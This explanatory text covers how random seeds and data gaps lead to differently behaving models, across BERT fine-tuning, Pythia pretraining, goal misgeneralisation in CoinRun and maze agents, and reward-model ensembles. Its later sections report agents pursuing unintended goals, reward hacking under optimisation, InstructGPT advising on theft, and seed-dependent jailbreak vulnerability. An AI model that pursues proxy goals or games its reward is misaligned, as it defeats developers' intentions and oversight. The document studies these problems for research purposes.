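
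In an earlier independent study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) found large differences from the fine-tuning seed alone. They fine-tuned the smaller public version of BERT 100 times to decide whether one sentence follows from another, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. On held-out examples, accuracy ranged from 83.6% to 84.8%, and two models chosen at random gave the same answer 93.1% of the time.

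Their stress test targeted the assumption that a sentence implies any other sentence made up only of its words, a shortcut that often works on the training data. The shortcut fails when the subject and object change places. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On such pairs, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% across the 100 models.

The better models were not simply rejecting every pair, since every model accepted at least 72% of the pairs in each group where the words overlapped and the inference held. But random guessing would score 50% on the swapped pairs, so even the best model had learned only part of the relevant grammar. Performance was fairly consistent on five of the test's six main categories, and the seed had its large effect on the sixth, where the word-overlap shortcut gives the wrong answer.

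*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work on the same 100 models. The models that used sentence structure and the ones that relied on shared words were in separate basins. A basin is a region of parameter settings with low error, separated from other basins by settings with higher error. This suggests that the seed sent training towards one of two solutions, and that a little more fine-tuning would probably not turn one kind of model into the other.

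D'Amour and colleagues repeated the sentence-inference experiment with their 100 large BERT models and again found almost no relation between held-out accuracy and scores on the shortcut test (a rank correlation of 0.07). Held-out accuracy was more closely related to scores on tests with spelling mistakes (correlations of 0.40 and 0.43), so choosing the model with the best held-out score would help somewhat on those tests. Scores on different stress tests were mostly only weakly related, so a model that passes one may still fail another.

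### How equal scores can hide different models

A tiny change early in training can affect a model's final predictions about as much as changing the random seed. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) trained pairs of small image classifiers from the same seed, but multiplied a single weight in one classifier of each pair by 1.001 early in training. After 128 passes through the training data, the two classifiers gave different predictions for 5.14% of the test images, compared with 5.19% for pairs with completely different seeds. Changing the numerical precision of the first training step had a similar effect.

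The seed is a convenient way to vary training, but other sources of randomness can have similar effects. Apicella and colleagues found that the source of randomness made little difference on image data, which is consistent with this. Recording the seed therefore doesn't guarantee that a developer will get the same model again on other hardware, because a rounding difference may be enough to change it.

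Such sensitivity would be harmless if the resulting models differed only in trivial ways. To show why they may not, D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified neural network, the random-feature model, whose errors they could calculate exactly for very large networks. Its prediction for an input x is

f(x) = θᵀσ(Wx).

The input x is a list of d numbers. The matrix W, which plays the role of the random seed, contains random weights that training never changes. Multiplying x by W gives one number for each of N artificial neurons, and the function σ sets the negative ones to zero. Training chooses θ, the weight of each neuron in the final sum.

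Suppose there are n training examples and more than n neurons. Many choices of θ then fit every example exactly, as the single equation a + b = 2 has many solutions. A common training method finds the smallest θ that fits, which in the equation would be a = b = 1. This determines θ for a given W, so only the choice of W remains arbitrary.

In the limit where the input dimension d, the number of training examples n and the number of hidden units N grow in fixed proportion, two networks with independently drawn random first-layer weights W have the same error on new data from the training source. But the functions they compute are almost as different as two functions with that error can be. To show the consequence, D'Amour and colleagues calculated a small vector, x₀, to increase one network's error, and added it to every test input. That network's error tripled, while the error of a network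 with a different W barely changed.

The held-out score does not reveal this weakness, and its direction depends on the random draw. But the analysis is little evidence of how often the weakness would matter in use, because x₀ was calculated from the network's own weights. A new retinal camera changes images independently of the random seed, so experiments are needed to measure how badly such changes affect particular models.

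The same problem arises without neural networks. A polygenic risk score predicts a trait by adding up small contributions from many genetic variants. People tend to inherit neighbouring variants together, so the data often can't show which of them affects the trait. Developers therefore sort highly correlated variants into groups and use one representative of each. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye by choosing different representatives each time, with no training seed involved.

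All 1,000 scores performed about equally well on held-out data from the mainly British population used for training. Their performance varied far more among people whom the study classed as non-British, and the rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. The score that used representative variants chosen by a standard program did slightly better than the rest on the British data but no better on the non-British data. One likely reason for the wider variation is that two variants which nearly always occur together in one population may separate more often in another. A score that used the wrong variant then loses accuracy, even though nothing in the original data showed that it was the wrong choice.

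### Is the variation only noise?

A test set is a finite sample, so two equally good models will usually get different scores on it. Jordan argues that most of the variation between ordinary training runs comes from this. To test the idea, he trained 60,000 small classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, each with a different seed. Their accuracy averaged 94.42%, and the best and worst differed by 1.4 points. That looks like a substantial difference in quality, since a new method in this field may claim an improvement of less than one point.

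He then split the 10,000 test images into two halves. If some seeds really produced better models, the models that did well on one half should also do well on the other. The top quarter of models on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second, and the best model on the first half was not above average on the second. This suggests that the best seeds' high scores were mostly luck.

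This happens because the models' mistakes on different images are almost independent. Take two of the test images, one that 36.2% of the models classified correctly and one that 60.7% did. If success on one had no bearing on success on the other, 22.0% of the models should have got both right, and 21.8% did. When mistakes are independent, they partly cancel out over a large test set. If εᵢ is the share of models that get image i wrong, and there are n images, the variance in test error due to independent mistakes is

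Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ) / n².

For CIFAR-10 this gives a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. The small excess is evidence of real differences in quality. Subtracting the expected variance from the measured variance and multiplying by n/(n − 1) gives an unbiased estimate of the variance that would remain with unlimited test images. The corresponding standard deviation was about 0.03 points.

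This result supports part of the argument about underspecification, because it confirms that the models are about equally good on data like their training data. It also makes the second of D'Amour and colleagues' checks less informative than it looks. If differences in held-out scores are mostly noise, they can't predict much, so a correlation near zero is expected. The case for underspecification then depends on whether the stress-test differences are real, and these could also be noise because stress tests are finite samples too.

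Jordan's own experiments show that they often are. He trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and estimated how much their accuracy would vary on unlimited data of each kind. The standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.18 points on ObjectNet and 0.26 points on a collection of sketches. With that much variation on sketches, a set of 50 models would typically include two whose true accuracy differs by more than one point. He also found real variation in some unstable training runs. When he fine-tuned large BERT 1,000 times to recognise sentences with the same meaning, the standard deviation was 2.2 points. Sampling noise explained little of that variation, though it explained most of the variation in the smaller BERT.

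The same reasoning applies to D'Amour and colleagues' distorted photographs. We can't calculate the sum above without the models' individual answers, but it can't exceed p(1 − p)/n, where p is average accuracy. Setting n to 50,000, the number of photographs in ImageNet's validation set, gives an upper limit on the variation in accuracy that independent mistakes could produce. All values in the table except accuracy are standard deviations in percentage points.

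| Photographs | ResNet-50: average accuracy | Measured variation | Upper limit for noise | BiT: average accuracy | Measured variation | Upper limit for noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 | 0.19 | 86.2% | 0.1 | 0.15 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 0.18 | 55.5% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 0.13 | 46.2% | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 0.13 | 51.5% | 0.8 | 0.22 |
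| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 0.22 | 72.3% | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Noise clearly can't explain the results for pixelation, contrast and blur. Variation among the ResNet-50 models on pixelated images is about 13 times what noise could produce. The results for brightness are less clear. The ResNet-50 models vary only slightly more than noise could produce, and the BiT models vary by about as much as noise could produce, so these figures don't establish that the BiT models really differ in how they handle brightness.

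D'Amour and colleagues tested whether accuracy on ObjectNet varied more between models than it would if mistakes were distributed at random among them. It did, with a p-value of 0.002 for ResNet-50 and below 0.001 for BiT. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the p-values were 0.203 and 0.474, which is consistent with noise. Jordan reached the same conclusion about both datasets with different networks and a different method, so the ObjectNet result is well supported even though the differences in accuracy are small.

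The spread in scores that McCoy and colleagues found is too large to be noise. Even with only 100 test sentences, independent mistakes would produce a standard deviation of at most 5 points, and their models' scores spanned 66 points. The models therefore differ in how they treat the construction tested. But the sentences in this group are all of that one grammatical type, so the result doesn't show that some models understand grammar better in general.

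The gender results probably reflect real differences too, but the evidence is less direct. The large F statistics show that the pretraining seed affected scores on the occupations in the test, though a different list of occupations might rank the models in another order. So D'Amour and colleagues compared the similarity scores of 20 fine-tunings of one pretrained model. The main pattern of disagreement accounted for 22% of the variation. Models at one extreme of this pattern treated "man" and "nurse", or "woman" and "carpenter", as a poor match, while models at the other didn't. Unrelated mistakes would be unlikely to line up with stereotypes this way.

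The genetic result is harder to judge. Noise lowers a rank correlation, so a correlation of 0.135 alone does not show that the scores differ in how well they transfer. The wider variation in the non-British group is better evidence, although part of it may be noise if that group was much smaller than the British one.

### Language models trained from scratch

Most of these experiments used image classifiers or varied only the last stage of training. But a modern assistant gets most of its abilities from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next fragment of text. For *PolyPythias* (2025), van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues trained 45 new versions of the Pythia language models to see how much depends on the seed at that stage. With the five originals, these cover ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. The seed determined both the starting weights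 and how the training text was divided into batches.

They found pretraining largely stable. Models of the same size reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests, went through the same phases of learning at about the same time, and represented information such as parts of speech and sentence structure to a similar degree. The only exceptions were two of the 50 runs, both of models with 410 million parameters, in which the error on the training text suddenly jumped and accuracy dropped.

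Individual answers were much less stable than average accuracy. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. By the end of training, kappa between models with different seeds was about 0.5. On a four-option test with answers spread evenly over the options, two such models would choose the same answer about 62% of the time. Some of this disagreement is expected, because models this small often guess.

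They also measured gender bias, which varied a lot between seeds. They attribute this variation to the tests, which are small and contain poor questions, rather than to real differences in bias. D'Amour and colleagues scored their five pretrained BERT models on StereoSet, a test of social stereotypes, and found a range of 3.35 points, more than the gap between the top six models on the public leaderboard. Some of that range could also be due to the test.

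Even when average performance is stable across seeds, particular abilities can differ greatly. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) uses the same ten-seed Pythia models and finds that some abilities appear suddenly during training, at a time that depends partly on chance. It links each sudden gain to the model learning which earlier words to attend to for the task. It also cites evidence that, for many tasks, models of the same size fall into two groups depending on the seed, those that solve the task reliably and those that fail, and that the share that succeed grows with model size.

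*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) looks for the same two groups in somewhat larger models, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Its experiments reset a pretrained model's last attention layer and output layer and then continue training, 80 times for each mixture of training data. It proposes that a small model can't learn everything, so abilities compete for limited capacity and the seed influences which ones the model learns. Because most of each model came from the same pretraining run, these experiments are weaker evidence about training from scratch.

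The seed can also affect a model's predictions about ordinary text. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the probabilities that models trained with different seeds assign to the next token. During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, and later slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. The models agreed more on common words and grammatical words such as "the" than on rarer words and content words, so two models may sound alike but differ in the words that matter most to the reader.

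Results from models with over a billion parameters are mixed and depend on what the researchers measured. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports eight pretraining runs of a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on many tests varied greatly between seeds, even when the training text came in the same order and only the starting weights changed. Performance was fairly stable on a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages and on predicting text from Wikipedia. In the 3B configuration of *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), average performance over a range of tasks was 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds. On a grammar test the spread was 1.6 points, enough for the training method under study to look slightly harmful with one seed and helpful with another.

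Differences between pretraining runs can also persist through later safety training. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave one-billion-parameter models the same safety training. They found that which requests a model refused depended more on its pretraining run than on its pretraining data.

All of these models are much smaller than the ones companies deploy. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, about a thousand times as many as the largest model in *PolyPythias*. According to van der Wal and colleagues, researchers trained a seven-billion-parameter model with ten different seeds in 2024 but did not release the intermediate versions they analysed.

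It isn't clear how the effect of the seed changes with model size. Larger models trained from different seeds agree more on the next fragment of text, and more of their seeds acquire a given ability. But the only two unstable runs in *PolyPythias* were at its largest size, and BiT varied more between seeds than ResNet-50 on images with altered contrast, although it was better on average. Behaviours that vary between seeds in small models may also become consistent in larger ones while harder behaviours still vary. Testing this directly would mean pretraining a very large model several times, and cost already limits researchers to a few seeds at around one billion parameters.

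## How reinforcement learning agents acquire different goals from the same reward

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, and receives a numerical score, called the reward, for the results. Training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. Agents trained in the same way can differ in the goals they pursue, whereas the differences between classifiers are in how well they cope with, for example, a new camera or an unusual sentence. This can happen because two goals may earn the same reward on every training level and lead to different behaviour only later.

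### The coin at the right-hand end

In CoinRun, a simple platform game, the agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on 100,000 levels with the coin always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran skilfully to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent in new conditions competently pursues an unintended goal that earned the same reward in training as the intended one.

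Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a *CoinRun* agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, mostly by running into it on the way. A program that just moved and jumped to the right at random got it in 55.50%. The researchers think the trained agent's small advantage came from avoiding monsters and lava.

In training, the coin lay next to a wall, so the agent might have learned to head for the wall rather than to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, and it carried on to the right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The agent also has a critic, a component that predicts future reward and helps train the component that chooses actions. The critic gave its highest values to positions just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference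 to its predictions. The two components had therefore learned to track different things from the same rewards.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at pursuing it, and more variation helped further. According to Armstrong and colleagues' figures, an agent that always went right would miss the coin in about 41% of those levels, or less than 1% of all training levels, so a very small difference in reward was enough to change the goal the agents learned.

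Including training levels that separate the two goals does not always prevent an agent from learning the wrong one. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the others, so its average score is within α of the best possible. If training accepts any agent within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, it can accept this agent, which belongs to the near-optimal set when that set is defined by reward instead of error.

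Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in mazes where it usually lay in the top left corner. With ordinary training, the mouse learned to go to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. In a maze where the cheese usually lay on a dish, it was enough to place the cheese away from the dish in about 1% of levels. They then used a program that trains the agent more on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best achievable score. With this program, the mouse in the corner maze learned to go to the cheese even when only 1% of levels had it outside the corner. But the program must find or create such levels, and it must estimate the best achievable score. In a harder game with keys and chests, poor estimates made one version of the method worse than ordinary training.

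These results are averages over several seeds, so a middling average could mean that every mouse went for the cheese some of the time, or that some mice always did and others never did. For CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues report that the failure was consistent across several seeds, which suggests that the agents shared a bias towards the easier goal. Each run took about 30 hours on a graphics processor, so training enough agents to find rare exceptions would have taken a lot of computing time.

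### Several rewards behind one behaviour

Langosco and colleagues compare the problem to one in inverse reinforcement learning, where a researcher watches an agent act and tries to infer the reward it is maximising. Several reward functions usually explain the same behaviour, so the true one is unidentifiable. Langosco and colleagues follow a 2016 paper by Amin and Singh in distinguishing two causes of this unidentifiability.

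An observer may be unable to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour for two reasons. First, some changes to a reward function don't affect behaviour in any situation. If the coin in the game CoinRun were worth 20 instead of 10, the best way to play would be the same on every level. An observer could never distinguish these two rewards by watching the agent, but would rarely need to. Second, two rewards may require different behaviour in some situations, but the observer has only seen situations where they require the same behaviour. Someone who watches a perfect CoinRun player on the training levels, where the coin is always at the right-hand end, can't tell whether it is playing for the coin or to reach that end. Watching it play one level with the coin in the middle could show which.

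Goal misgeneralisation can arise from this second cause. The developer knows that the reward is for the coin, but training uses only the rewards the agent receives, which fit both goals. After training, the developer, like the observer, can't tell which goal the agent acquired by watching it play more levels of the same kind.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formalises the argument. If two goals have the same optimal policies throughout training but conflict elsewhere, a procedure that may return any capable agent that performs optimally in training may return one with the wrong goal. The proof assumes that training could produce any such agent, so it does not show how often training produces an agent with the wrong goal, or whether repeated runs would produce the same agent.

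### A correct reward doesn't guarantee a correct goal

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and contrast it with specification gaming, in which the developer rewards the wrong thing and the system exploits the mistake. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly distinguishes misspecified goals from misgeneralised ones, and uses the coin experiment to illustrate the second. The reward in CoinRun was correct on every level, so there was no faulty reward to fix.

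Like D'Amour and colleagues, Shah and colleagues start from models that score equally well in training. Chance and inductive bias, the tendency of a type of model and training method to find some solutions more readily than others, determine which of these models training finds. Agents trained from different seeds will share a goal if inductive bias strongly favours it, but the seed can determine which goal an agent learns if inductive bias favours neither. Shah and colleagues expect that inductive bias will usually make one goal much more likely than the other.

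"Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals" gives an example using Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the model asks a user for the values of unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. Every sample had exactly two unknowns. Gopher correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer only after the user had told it. The samples fitted both "ask for what you need" and "always ask something first". The prompt also instructed the model to give the value once all variables were known, which should have ruled out the second rule, but the model followed the pattern in the samples.

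This example shows only one model's tendency, because Shah and colleagues did not retrain Gopher, and another training run might have produced a model that interpreted the same samples differently. They also describe a less certain case. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained on human ratings to be helpful, truthful and harmless, gave detailed advice when a user asked how to steal from a grocery shop. If the ratings covered few harmful requests, the goal of giving informative answers would have earned the same reward as the intended goal. But the raters were told to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded such an answer, in which case the reward itself was wrong. Shah and colleagues leave open which explanation is correct.

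### Agents that lack skill and agents with another goal

A new seed can also produce an agent that is simply worse at its task. To tell this apart from a different goal, a researcher has to check whether the agent is still competent in the new conditions.

Shah and colleagues show both kinds of failure in one agent, which had to visit coloured spheres in an order it didn't know. In training, a partner that knew the order often went ahead, and the agent learned to follow it. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck in one place. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it navigated the obstacles well but kept following the partner and incurring penalties, even though its input included them. Only the second failure is goal misgeneralisation, and it was the worse of the two because the agent would have scored higher by standing still.

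Langosco and colleagues propose a formal test of whether an agent was heading for a goal or following a fixed rule that turns what it sees into a movement. The test averages the probability of the agent's path over many possible goals and over many possible rules, and counts the agent as goal-directed if the first average is higher. They tried it on paths constructed to imitate each kind of failure in a small grid. A path to the goal's former location had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that wandered at random because its starting point had changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that Langosco and colleagues' definition also requires the agent's reward to be low but doesn't fix what counts as low.

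Researchers don't always apply the term "goal misgeneralisation" this strictly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) uses it for an agent that gets stuck when the goal or the surrounding lava moves. Shah and colleagues require that the agent could still achieve the intended goal in the new conditions, and an agent that gets stuck shows little sign that it could.

### Colour or shape: the same training repeated 1,000 times

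Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently following colour rather than shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated this choice in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* by training more than 1,000 agents and testing them in over 10 million episodes.

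The researchers found flaws in the original test. The game shrinks each picture before the agent receives it, which made the line invisible about half the time but the gem only about 20% of the time. The two yellows also differed slightly. So the researchers built a simpler five-by-five maze with pure colours and no dead ends. A training run took about 40 minutes of processor time instead of 40 hours, which made it practical to train 100 agents from different seeds. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 new levels.

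The study measured competence and preference separately. A trained agent took about four steps to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent that moved at random. Preference was the share of levels on which the agent reached one object before the other. An agent heading for one object steps on the other by accident about 20% of the time, so the study treated 80% as a full preference.

Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, though several competent agents had no preference. When a green line replaced the red one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. Both groups included fully competent agents, so retraining with a new seed was enough to change which object a skilled agent went for. Sampling noise, the concern behind one of D'Amour and colleagues' checks, can't explain this difference, because the standard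 error of a preference measured on 1,000 levels is at most 1.6 percentage points.

The explanation lies in how the agent receives colour. A digital image consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is red plus green. On a black background the objects appear as follows:

| Object | In the red grid | In the green grid |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (the training goal) | line | line |
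| Red line | line | nothing |
| Green line | nothing | line |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem |

An agent can find the yellow line through either the red grid or the green one. If it uses the green grid, a green line looks exactly like its training goal but a red line is invisible, so it should choose the green line over the gem and the gem over the red line. An agent that uses the red grid should do the reverse. An apparent preference for colour or shape would then result from an arbitrary choice of grid.

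To test this, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds. When offered a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly between them, and many had no strong preference. Agents that preferred the green line also tended to prefer the gem to the red line, which fits the explanation. But this relationship accounted for only 56% of the variation (R² = 0.56). One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem, so shape seems to have affected its choices too.

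Another result contradicts the simple explanation. A red line on black is visible in only one grid, so agents trained to find it should have had no choice of grid. Yet when Ramanauskas and Şimşek offered 100 such agents a yellow line and a red gem, about half pursued each, and the researchers could not explain why. In related tests, agents trained on red seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps treating them as walls.

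With the original textures, most agents made the same choice between the red line and the gem. These textures contain uneven amounts of red, green and blue, which probably made one grid more useful than the other. On a plain black background, where red and green were more evenly matched, agents were much more divided. This suggests that the seed matters most when two solutions are about equally easy to learn, and that otherwise a shared bias leads most agents to the same solution. However, the seed also determined the training levels, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between agents came from their starting weights.

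To look for rare behaviour, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to find a white line, which is visible in all three grids, and gave each agent 11 tests. Only one, Agent-439, was highly competent and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour, which is a failure of competence. One case in 512 gives only a rough estimate of the true rate, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also searched many measurements for oddities, which makes it likely that some agent would stand out. But Agent-439's preference held over 1,000 levels, so the behaviour is real. If the true rate is about 1 in 500, a researcher who trained 100 agents would miss such a case about 82% of the time.

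### Newer experiments and language-model agents

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied how an agent's whole training history affects the goals it pursues later. They trained 108 agents in mazes to reach one coloured shape, or first one and then another, and then had each agent choose between objects in 276 pairs. The agents' choices were fairly coherent, since scoring every object for each agent predicted which object it would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs not used to calculate the scores. Shape generally mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found, so neither feature is easier for agents in general.

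Earlier goals also continued to influence agents after training on new ones. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value. Training raises the values of the current goal's features until their sum reaches a target. Suppose the target is 4, all values start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on a red cross raises "red" and "cross" to 2 each. Further training on a red ring starts from a sum of 2, so "red" rises to 3 and "ring" to 1, while "cross" stays at 2. The agent would therefore tend to choose a black cross over a black ring, although its latest training was on rings.

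They trained each agent with a single seed, so the experiment doesn't measure variance between seeds directly. But a version of their model with one set of 57 fitted numbers shared by all 298 agents predicted the agents' preferences well from training histories alone. This should have been impossible if the seed had determined most of the preferences. The remaining error could come from the seed or from the model's simplicity.

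Some studies of reinforcement learning with language-model agents report their seeds but measure scores rather than goals. *ML-AutoResearch* (2026) describes machine learning research agents at two sizes, each trained from three seeds, and reports average gains of 4.4% and 4.0%. In *Outcome-Mass Alignment* (2026), each original main result comes from one training run with seed 0, and additional experiments use two seeds. Similar scores in such studies would not show that the agents have the same goal, just as a perfect record on the CoinRun training levels does not.

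### Training an agent on several possible rewards

If the training rewards fit several goals, a developer can keep more than one as a candidate and choose later. Armstrong and colleagues tried this on CoinRun with an algorithm called ACE. Like Lee, Yao and Finn's method for classifiers, ACE uses unlabelled examples from the new conditions to find where the candidates disagree.

1. The agent trains on levels with the coin at the right-hand end, which supply examples of rewarded and unrewarded situations.
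2. It explores 50 levels with the coin moved, mostly going right, and saves images from the first 50 steps of each. It receives no reward there.
3. ACE uses both sets of images to produce two reward functions. One gives a high score for reaching the right-hand end and the other for reaching the coin.
4. A person looks at a high-scoring image for each function and picks the one that shows the intended goal.
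5. The agent trains for another 100,000 steps on levels with the coin moved, using the chosen function as its reward.

The resulting agent got the coin in 71.70% of 50,000 test levels, compared with 59.13% for the standard agent, and turned back for coins that the standard agent left behind. The person's choice between two candidate functions in step 4 adds one bit of information about the goal, so Armstrong and colleagues' claim that the method uses no new reward information in the new levels is true only of the game's own reward. The choice helps only if one of the candidates is right. Some of the improvement may also come from extra practice on the new kind of level, which the standard agent didn't get. ACE is proprietary, so other researchers can't easily check how it produces the two functions.

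A version without the human choice maximised the average of the two rewards and got the coin in 65.42% of levels. This agent tried to achieve both goals, which isn't possible in every task. In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, reaching either the line or the gem ends the episode, so the agent can achieve only one goal. The average reward would be the same for both objects, so someone would still have to say which one the developer wanted.

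## How gaps in preference data and written guidelines lead to different assistants

In *CoinRun*, the agent earns a reward for reaching a coin. No rule that simple can define a good answer, so developers of AI assistants use preference training. They ask people to compare answers, train one model to predict their choices, and use its predictions as the reward for training another.

1. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person marks the better one. Developers collect tens or hundreds of thousands of these comparisons.
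2. A second model, the reward model, learns from the comparisons to give any answer a score.
3. The developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score higher, usually by reinforcement learning. A penalty discourages it from moving too far from its starting behaviour.

Step 2 usually relies on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores:

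P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and a two-point lead raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to 88%. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a prompt changes none of these probabilities, so the arbitrary offset is harmless with a single reward model.

The comparisons can also leave a more serious gap. Suppose the preferred answer in every training pair contains three correct facts in 150 words, and the rejected answer contains one correct fact in 50 words. Rule A gives a point for each correct fact, and rule B gives a point for every 50 words.

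| Answer | Correct facts | Words | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pair, preferred | 3 | 150 | 3 | 3 |
| Training pair, rejected | 1 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| New pair, concise | 3 | 100 | 3 | 2 |
| New pair, padded | 1 | 300 | 1 | 6 |

Both rules predict the training choices with the same 88% confidence, and testing them on held-out pairs from the same source can't distinguish them. They make different predictions for the new pair, and a language model trained with rule B could raise its score just by writing more.

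Optimisation against a reward model favours the highest-scoring answers, including those whose scores are too high. It is therefore more like the vector that D'Amour and colleagues calculated to increase one network's error than like a new retinal camera, which is not chosen to exploit a particular model's errors.

### Reward models that agree until optimisation

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) applied the seed experiment to reward models. The team included D'Amour and Heller, who had worked on the original experiments. The team pretrained the language model T5 from scratch with five seeds at each of three sizes, from 220 million to three billion parameters, then fine-tuned each copy with five further seeds on each of three tasks. This gave 25 reward models per task and size. The tasks were judging summaries of Reddit posts, judging an assistant's replies,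 and checking whether news summaries were consistent with the article.

On held-out data, the 25 models performed almost equally well. At the largest size, they picked the preferred Reddit summary 71.4% of the time on average (standard deviation 0.8 points) and the preferred reply 69.2% of the time (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The simplest way to optimise against a reward model is best-of-n, in which the language model writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. Eisenstein and colleagues then had the other reward models score the chosen answer. These are the average scores for Reddit summaries at the largest size:

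| Reward model giving the score | Single summary | Best of 64 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that made the choice | 0.67 | 2.88 | 2.21 |
| Same pretraining seed, different fine-tuning seed | 0.67 | 2.63 | 1.96 |
| Different pretraining seed | 0.67 | 2.35 | 1.68 |

Reward models from other pretraining runs registered only about three quarters of the gain. The first row is bound to be somewhat inflated, because the highest of 64 scores is likely to contain a lucky error. But the models in the other two rows weren't used to make the choice, so this kind of luck can't explain the difference between those rows. Reward models from the same pretraining run must share some of their errors.

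Two reward models with different pretraining seeds picked the same summary out of 64 only 26% of the time, compared with 43% for two that shared a pretraining seed. As reinforcement learning tuned a language model to one reward model's peculiarities, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank its summaries, especially when the penalty for changing the language model was weak.

### What ensembles repaired

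If reward models make different mistakes, combining their scores should help. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five and tried the mean, the median, the minimum, and the mean minus the standard deviation. The Bradley–Terry model allows any constant to be added to a reward model's scores, which is harmless for a single model but makes the median meaningless when the constants differ between models. The researchers fixed this with a small training penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

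A larger reward model scored the chosen answers and answers from the unoptimised language model. The table gives the share of prompts on which the chosen answer scored higher. For the ensembles, it uses the mean.

| Reward used to choose | Reddit summaries, best of 64 | Assistant's replies, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Five with the same pretraining seed | 87.3% | 80.5% |
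| Five with different pretraining seeds | 90.0% | 81.6% |

The judge was trained on the same comparisons as the models it was judging, so it may have made the same mistakes. Ratings from a separate language model, PaLM 2, also favoured the ensembles, but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for replies.

Ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in ways the developer wouldn't endorse. With the smallest reward models, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.01 lowered the larger judge's average score for Reddit summaries from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model. With an ensemble of five differently pretrained models, the score still fell from −0.37 to −0.82. PaLM 2 also detected reward hacking that the larger judge missed.

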